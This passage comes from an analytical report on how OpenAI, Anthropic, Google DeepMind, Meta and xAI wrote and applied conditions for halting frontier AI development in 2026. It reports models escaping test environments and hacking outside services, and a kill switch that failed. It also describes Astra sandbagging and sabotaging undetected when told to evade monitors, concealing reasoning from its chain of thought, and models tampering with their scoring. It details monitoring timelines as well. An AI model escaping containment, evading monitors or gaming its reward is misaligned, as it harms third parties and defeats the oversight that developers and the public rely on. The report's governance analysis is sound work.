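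The wording also makes the halt easy to end. OpenAI only has to specify a standard, which it could do in a day. It does not have to publish the standard or get an outsider's approval. The safeguards must then reduce the risk sufficiently while development continues, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Amendments go through the same process, so the people who would have to order a halt can also change the rule that requires it.

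The 2025 version added an escape clause. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 clause did not include that last condition. OpenAI did not rely on the clause in its August and September posts about Astra, although competition was intense, so the episode tests the duty rather than the exception to it.

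### From the July incident to the October restart

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services (Fortune, 2026). One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI's monitoring system was not running on the model that escaped. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

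The models were taking a test of their hacking ability at the time, so the test itself caused the damage that the condition was supposed to prevent. A safety framework depends on such tests because staff cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold unless they try to draw out everything it can do. The 2025 text therefore calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models were running with reduced safeguards to allow full testing, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

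The framework's requirements also did not cover the incident. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, which required the company to secure the model against theft and guard against unauthorised actions by the model in large-scale internal use. Only a Critical rating required it to contain the full range of cyber risks during development.

The written condition became relevant a few weeks later. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which had not been involved in the July incident. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and selected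 safety organisations test the model. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company needed "a little longer to do this safely" and that he hoped it would not be too long.

In its 2023 example, OpenAI imagined having six months' warning of a critical cyber score. It released its first model with a High cyber rating in February, and about six months later it found that it could no longer rule out Critical. It found this by testing a model that already existed, so it had to tighten its controls while the work was under way.

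On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other research jobs were waiting until they met the new security requirements. OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, because the new models called for a broader approach.

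Astra received its Critical rating on 1 September, the first OpenAI had given any model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so its staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than Sol. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

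OpenAI judged in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The next stop followed an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI halted training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a digest of a report in The Verge. Later that month the company also dropped the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to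 the headline of Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). By 23 October OpenAI had turned to resuming frontier training with stronger defences, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

### Which stops the written condition caused

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work in August for different reasons, but news reports often treated the stops as a single pause. Two of these reports were each partly right. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributed the pause in frontier training to the model that had escaped, and *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) described a slowdown that the Preparedness Framework required.

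| What OpenAI stopped | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July incident, with a gradual return | Hugging Face incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | From 7 August, with many jobs still paused on 18 August | Possible Critical rating |
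| Release of Astra | Until 3 September | Possible Critical rating |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August | Both |
| Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | From 20 September | September escape |

The cause of the two-week halt is the hardest to establish. On 18 August OpenAI gave the July incident and the early evidence about Astra as joint reasons for slowing down, and it told reporters that the new measures were "not simply a reaction" to the breach, in the words of Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in its account of the path to release, the company wrote that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its infrastructure. None of its posts gives the halt's start or end date. If the halt began in July, the finding about Astra cannot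 have caused it, although it may have affected how OpenAI used the time.

The large run was more plausibly held back by both the July escape and the possible Critical rating. OpenAI delayed the run, which was meant to produce future versions of Astra, while it set higher security standards for the training environment. The escape had shown that the old standards were too low, and the possible Critical rating meant that Astra's own training needed the strictest ones.

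The effects that can still be attributed to the written condition are a pause in some Astra work, universal monitoring of the model, and a delay of at most about four weeks between the first finding and the release. These effects are real but smaller than the headlines suggested, since other research and work on customer products continued throughout. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping".

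### What was stopped and what the text demanded

Taken literally, the 2025 text required OpenAI, once a model was Critical, to halt further development until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. It continued training and evaluations that met the new controls, and it kept smaller runs going while the largest was on hold.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. On 7 August, Astra was only possibly Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the assessment was preliminary and that it had not yet classified the model. The framework required extra safeguards for any model that OpenAI forecast would reach Critical, but it was unclear whether a forecast also required a halt. OpenAI could also argue that its new controls were the missing standard. If so, it specified the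 standard and paused whatever fell short of it, which is close to what the framework required.

That defence is difficult to check because OpenAI had published no Critical standard with which outsiders could compare its controls. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had spent the weeks since the July incident defining the stronger requirements and had started to implement them. It was therefore still developing the standard while some Astra work continued. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI held Astra to the same requirements on 7 August and on 1 September.

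OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it rated Astra as Critical, and it announced the rating together with its conclusion that the safeguards were good enough. It had never declared a model Critical while admitting that its safeguards were inadequate, the one situation in which it would indisputably have had to halt. Anthropic similarly applied its rule once it was ready to comply, when it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025.

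The delay could be innocent, because expert tests against real, well-defended software take time and a developer should not announce a final rating before they are done. OpenAI also applied its strictest controls from the day it first had doubts, so the delay did not let it avoid them. But the company controlled how long the tests took. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt could keep a model in the "cannot rule out" stage until the safeguards were finished, and its public record would look much the same.

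OpenAI departed most clearly from its 2025 expectation that it would update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite eleven days after it could no longer rule that level out. On 28 September, nearly four weeks after the formal rating and release, it was still working on a framework for its new practices. The expectation was weaker than a promise, but the update was supposed to set the standard for ending a halt.

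The outcome only partly matches the 2023 example. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the larger run resumed. The 2023 text also asked for dependable proof that a model would not begin critically dangerous tasks on its own, and OpenAI had evidence on this point. In tests inspired by the July incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and the 2023 example included an outside audit to confirm such judgements.

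### The conditions for resuming work

The most useful result of August may be the list of conditions research teams had to meet before restarting. They had to run risky jobs in stronger isolation, cut off from the internet and other internal networks. They also had to gather more evidence, at more stages of training, that models were behaving as intended.

The monitoring requirements were the most specific. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These look at the model's actions and at its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while it works. OpenAI set two time limits of 30 minutes each:

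- The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes after it picks up worrying activity.
- If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

In the worst case, then, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. That is a long time for an AI agent to keep working, though far shorter than the week OpenAI took to learn of the July breach. The rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, they have covered every use of tools since 7 August.

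The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which is too high. If monitored activity uses 30% of a developer's computing power, for instance, a 20% overhead comes to 6% of the total. The overhead still matters for credibility, because it gives a developer a continuing reason to narrow the monitoring later, when public attention has moved on.

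OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in the monitors. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI did not find that Astra tends to do this unprompted, and across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags are less reassuring, however, when the model is also better at avoiding them.

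After the September halt, OpenAI moved from rules for individual jobs to safety documentation for each training run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI dated 28 September, proposed that developers "should be required" to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

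*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the reviews would work. A colleague who did not write the safety case would look for weaknesses in it and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if staff did not respond to a priority alert in time. If someone later found a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all affected runs would take effect. OpenAI would also publish the findings of its investigations into serious incidents.

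These rules are much closer to a complete abandonment condition than the 2025 framework was, because they specify the event, the people who decide and the action. A single veto is a stronger check than an advisory group whose recommendation the chief executive can reject. The automatic pause is stronger still, since it doesn't depend on people who may be tired, busy or reluctant to interrupt an expensive run. However, the veto holders all work for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them.

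Later measures further reduced the room for delay. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's statement of 18 November, describes training in environments with no internet connection and an automatic stop if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Publishing a tested time limit is sensible after a kill switch failed in September, but the limit doesn't include the time it takes someone to notice a problem and decide to act.

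### Did the condition work?

The favourable reading starts with OpenAI's disclosure. Outsiders had no access to Astra's test results and could not have known in early August that the model was near the threshold, but the company announced its doubt within a day, slowed the work and delayed the release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, reported that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". OpenAI had taken a similar step in June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

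The case also counts against the general worry that harsh conditions give a developer a reason never to find that the trigger has occurred. OpenAI did find that it had occurred, and said so publicly. One possible reason is that the required action was milder than it sounded. The company had to halt only "until" it had a standard, and it could meet that condition by writing one, so a Critical rating never carried the risk of an open-ended stop.

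Sceptics can point to the same feature, since the framework required OpenAI to halt but let it decide, with a valuable model nearly finished, what would be enough to continue. OpenAI then announced a new framework while it was applying the old one at this level for the first time. John Strand, who owns a security company, argued that AI developers had warned of the need for safeguards for more than a year without adopting them, and that someone else must hold them to account. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, quotes him alongside others who welcomed the slowdown.

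The sceptical reading fits the framework's wording better, but OpenAI's actions give more support to the favourable one. The rewrite should not count heavily against the company, since the 2025 text openly lacked a Critical standard and did not cover the High-level risks exposed by the July incident. Adding automatic pauses and individual vetoes is different from removing a duty to stop. The revision would weaken the framework if the final text left out the duty to halt, or let OpenAI define sufficient safeguards separately for each new model.

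The July and September escapes seem to have influenced OpenAI more than the threshold did. After each escape, the company stopped work across several models. In August, the possible Critical rating led it to stop only the Astra work that fell short of the new controls, although a capability threshold is meant to produce the same response before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI responded more strongly to the escapes partly because nobody has to argue about whether an escape happened, and the victims may go public if the developer does not.

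The September escape is also the best available check on OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were ready. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting its new security requirements in place, and 23 days later a model escaped from a restricted training environment. That model may have had nothing to do with the restarted run, but the requirements were supposed to secure the whole research environment, and OpenAI had to halt again. It later said that halting this time put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on its November proposal for limits that would also bind its rivals.

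## Anthropic's training delays of 2026

When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, its safety framework contained a threshold that called for a similar step. Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause in February 2026, but it delayed training twice later that year even though no written condition forced it to. In the summer it halted part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, and in November it postponed the start of training for its next model.

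### The summer halt

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests with their safeguards switched off, and a mistake in setting up an outside partner's test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the model had internet access by design.

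*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 31 August, lists what the company had stopped. Anthropic suspended outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks it also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning environments (scored sets of tasks on which a model practises) for unreleased models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described this as a pause in training unreleased models, which sounds broader than Anthropic's account.

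Anthropic continued to release models. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic has some alignment problems* that Claude Fable 5.1 had just come out, though he was fairly sure it had finished training some time before. He thought the halt was smaller than OpenAI's two-week stop, but this is hard to confirm because Anthropic did not give start or end dates or say how much of its training was affected.

Anthropic had a good reason to stop training as well as tests. It suspects that the incidents were partly caused by flawed training environments, in which cheating earns a high score or is the only way to score. Its staff deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with these flaws. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. If the suspicion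 is right, further training in flawed environments could make the next model more reckless, and sealing the test environment better would not prevent that.

Anthropic restarted the work as it put new monitoring in place. In the hacking tests, a classifier now looks for escape attempts, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Staff modified the version used in training to avoid teaching models to evade the monitor. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some risky environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier. These requirements are sensible, but Anthropic published them after restarting most of the work, so outsiders could not compare the restart with a standard set beforehand.

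An earlier effort at Anthropic came closer to a proper restart condition. In April, the company froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before reuse. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. These criteria belong to the April effort, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions them alongside the summer halt. Anthropic admits that the April effort overlooked evaluations, where the July incidents happened.

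Anthropic also planned for METR to review the incidents independently, but a review of what the models did would not necessarily show how much training the company had stopped.

### Six weeks in November

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the second delay on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a vast amount of text and other data.

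*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, by the forum user StanislavKrym (2026), reproduces the main passage of Amodei's statement. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted to protect the models' weights better and make the models act more reliably as their developers intend (alignment). Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

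Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That number means little without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work and to replace third-party parts of its software, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026).

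The delay applied to pretraining one model and did not stop Anthropic from developing or selling the models it already had. Amodei said Anthropic had also held back the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, conflated these two delays with the pretraining delay and so reported a six-week pause in releasing a model.

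In the announcement, Amodei wrote that "we" had decided, without naming the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The condition for restarting was also vague. Anthropic would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", a standard that the company set and would itself judge.

A reader responding to StanislavKrym asked how anyone could tell such a delay from ordinary scheduling. A developer that has just finished pretraining some models may want its computers for later stages of training anyway, and could present the gap in pretraining as a pause. Another reader replied that a sham would be so egregious that an insider would expose it. That is a fair answer for an outright lie, but staff are less likely to risk their jobs to challenge a generous description of a schedule that would have slipped anyway.

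An outsider would need the original schedule and records of how Anthropic used its computers to settle the matter. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, so they might be able to get both. Johnson describes this access but does not report that any of them checked the delay. Amodei had set a stricter standard in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which defined pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it.

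Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, a six-week delay gave up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. But six weeks is a short time for safety research. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year.

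### Whether any written condition applied

Amodei described the November measures as "voluntary and unilateral actions", and Anthropic's safety policy does not appear to have required either delay. The policy's remaining duties to delay depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and on what its competitors have, so an escape from a test does not trigger them.

The first part of that trigger may have been close by November. One of the policy's tests is a doubling of AI progress, and METR estimated a speed-up of roughly that size, much of which it attributed to help from AI. But METR compared Anthropic only with its own pace a year earlier, which is not the baseline the policy uses. Even if Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, it could hardly have produced clear evidence of a significant lead, because its rivals were at most a few months behind.

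Anthropic's November delay resembles its 2023 rule, under which it would not train a more capable model until its security was ready. The 2023 security requirements were public, but Anthropic has not published a definition of November's "higher standard". The delay does not contradict the argument about competition that Anthropic made when it dropped the old promise, because a six-week delay is much easier to survive than the open-ended stop that promise might have required. But if the company can accept a short delay in a close race, it could also promise one in advance.

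### The 14-day wait

Anthropic made one such promise in November. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better successor, which then does the same work faster.

The wait is a rule because Anthropic fixed the triggering event, the action and the length before any case arose. If the company used a new model for such research on the fifth day, it would have broken its commitment. It can't break the pretraining delay in a similar way, because it could start on any day in January and say that it was satisfied. The rule also takes effect without a test of dangerous capabilities, which avoids the ambiguous results that were a problem with Anthropic's earlier thresholds.

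The plan still has gaps. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, when training has ended, and which research counts as improving capabilities. It might get useful research out of a nearly finished model before the 14 days begin. Amodei offered the wait "as an experiment" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), so the company can end it without much embarrassment. He said only that the wait might grow longer.

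The wait usually costs less than 14 days, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, and the wait lasts w days, with more than w days of work at the old speed still to do. The next model then arrives later by

w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets research back by 7 days. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei recommends for legislation would set it back by 30 to 45 days. The Straits Times interpreted the difference between his recommendation and his company's practice as a sign of investor pressure.

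Häggström, who thinks the companies should stop altogether, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He imagines six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off, for which the formula would add less than 84 days of waiting in total. This is a strong objection while each generation takes months. The wait would matter more in runaway self-improvement, which it is meant to prevent. If a new model could otherwise build its successor in two days, the wait could stretch that to about two weeks.

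### Pressure from staff, investors and rivals

Some of the pressure to slow down came from inside the companies. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if needed. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes this as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited it with the summer's training pauses, though Anthropic gave the incidents as its reason.

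On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Amodei announced the pretraining delay on 30 November.

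Investors had reasons to oppose the delay. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest such offering on record, and the price soon fell below the $83 that the first buyers had paid. But on the day of Amodei's essay, the shares rose 15.9% to $106.45. One day's trading is not enough to show that investors liked the delay, but there was no immediate sign that they objected to it.

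Lotz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had also delayed its own training in September. Anthropic therefore lost less ground by waiting than it would have against a rival working at full speed, so its delay is weaker evidence of what it would do if OpenAI were pulling ahead.

### An example or an exception

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad-hoc decisions". The November delay was somewhat more predictable, since Anthropic gave a minimum length and a month for the restart, but nobody could have predicted the delay itself from a published rule.

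Verification depends on the embedded evaluators, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they can provide it. In September he argued that Anthropic could revise any of Amodei's proposals once they got in its way. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that the government requires those supervisors and that fines back them up. He expects that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there.

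METR's finding about the doubled pace is some evidence that evaluators can publish results that strengthen the case for restraint. It was not a hard test of their independence, because investors may also welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. Evaluators would face a harder test if they concluded that an announced delay was not genuine and had to decide whether to say so.

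Axios reported in August that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay. On this view, the November delay is better designed than the 14-day wait because its length depends on whether the safety work is finished. But outsiders can judge whether a developer took enough time only if it has published the standard it was trying to meet.

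Amodei argues for acting voluntarily because he expects it to start a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

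The events of 2026 only partly support Amodei. OpenAI disclosed its summer training pause first, and its disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, so Anthropic followed at least as much as it led. The November delay is better evidence for Amodei because, by his account, no incident forced it. It shows that a leading developer can delay a valuable training run without a law or a written commitment, at least for six weeks and while its main rival is also having problems.

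Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks much longer delays are needed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This abandonment condition depends on the company's leaders changing their minds rather than on a measurement, and outsiders would learn that it had been met only if those leaders chose to tell them.

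## Stop conditions in other developers' frameworks and in law

Anthropic and OpenAI slowed their work in 2026 under their own rules and judgements, but both were also among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments had arranged the commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI among the other signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that named the risks it would consider intolerable. In the most extreme case, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards could not keep the risks below its thresholds, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported.

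### What became of the Seoul promise

The promise was very broad on paper, since it covered development as well as release, but it lacked most of the other parts of a complete abandonment condition. Although the companies agreed to work with governments and others on the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, each company then wrote its own thresholds. No outside body had to read the test results, and a company that ignored the promise faced no penalty.

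Some signatories did not publish a framework. METR (2025) found twelve published frameworks in March 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated after September of that year, still listed twelve. Ten of these came from the sixteen original signatories. The six missing signatories were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

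In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), reported that writing a policy with stop conditions led companies to hire more security and safety staff than they otherwise would have. Managers tend to see the teams that build new models as essential to the business, and a written condition makes them realise that unfinished safety work could one day hold those teams up. METR advises companies on these policies, so Painter has seen the process closely but also has a stake in its success.

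The clause about development has fared worse than the clause about release. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, which AGORA reproduces in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), described putting further deployment or development on hold, or adding other protocols, if a model reached the thresholds before the safeguards were ready. Meta's earlier framework, in AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, gave the response to a critical risk as "Stop development". The newest versions read differently:

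| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Meta, version 2, April 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "Critical Capability Level" in weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation or AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks | The model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe if released (High) or during further development (Critical) | The company does not find the risk "acceptable" |
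| Who decides | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named |
| What must stop | Release; development only if security for the model's weights is inadequate | Release at High; development too at Critical | Development, release and use |
| Escape clause | Google may accept more risk, or weaker security, if comparable models have weak protection | Security at Critical only as far as is "commercially practicable" | None stated |
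| Amendment rule | Review at least once a year, with corporate governance bodies reviewing the new version | Review at least once a year | Periodic review; the company may change its approach |

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access to a model that could help people build weapons or attack computer systems, but not before Google develops the model further. Google's reasoning is sensible for misuse, because outsiders cannot misuse a model without access to it. It is less convincing for a model that causes harm by itself during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Google partly covers that case by requiring safeguards before high-risk internal use of models that are good at AI research or at evading human oversight.

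Inadequate security is the only remaining reason for Google to stop development. Google can avoid stopping by judging its existing security adequate because it matches other developers' security for similar models, or by deciding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If two developers each justify their security by pointing to the other's, neither has to improve it. Google does not have to announce when it uses the exception, so outsiders may never know.

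Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the fourth edition in 23 months, strengthened some requirements. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) describes a higher security standard, meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, and new tracked levels, which require proportionate safeguards against significant but less than severe harms. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, calls it an improvement but its governance section thin.

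On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's framework provides for this kind of restraint, which does not affect development.

#### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now labels the response to a critical risk "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than the label suggests, because Meta may continue developing such a model only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. According to Meta, work would stop in practice until then because the model's weights would need such tight access controls that the wider team could no longer work on them.

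Meta has the most precise trigger of the three companies. Its staff give a model simple hacking challenges and allow it ten attempts at each. If the model solves 75% or more of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and does not deploy it until harder, more realistic tests are finished. The rule therefore delays release while Meta is still unsure of the risk, and its numeric threshold is harder to dispute than a phrase such as "severe harm".

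A threshold can be precise and still be lenient. In an example about biological weapons, Meta would want a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a standard set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% of the time when users try to trick it. A model could meet the second threshold while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of these attempts. Meta describes the numbers as illustrative and may raise them for more dangerous models.

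#### xAI

xAI (2026) makes the broadest promise. It will proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The rest of the condition is nearly empty, since the company gives no number for an acceptable risk and names nobody to make the decision. Its previous version, by xAI (2025), stated that it set out "quantitative thresholds". Six months later they had gone.

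The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, raised Meta from sixth place to fourth and dropped xAI from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. The ranking covers much more than promises to stop, but it is consistent with the difference between the two texts. Mistral AI, another Seoul signatory, came last.

### What the laws add

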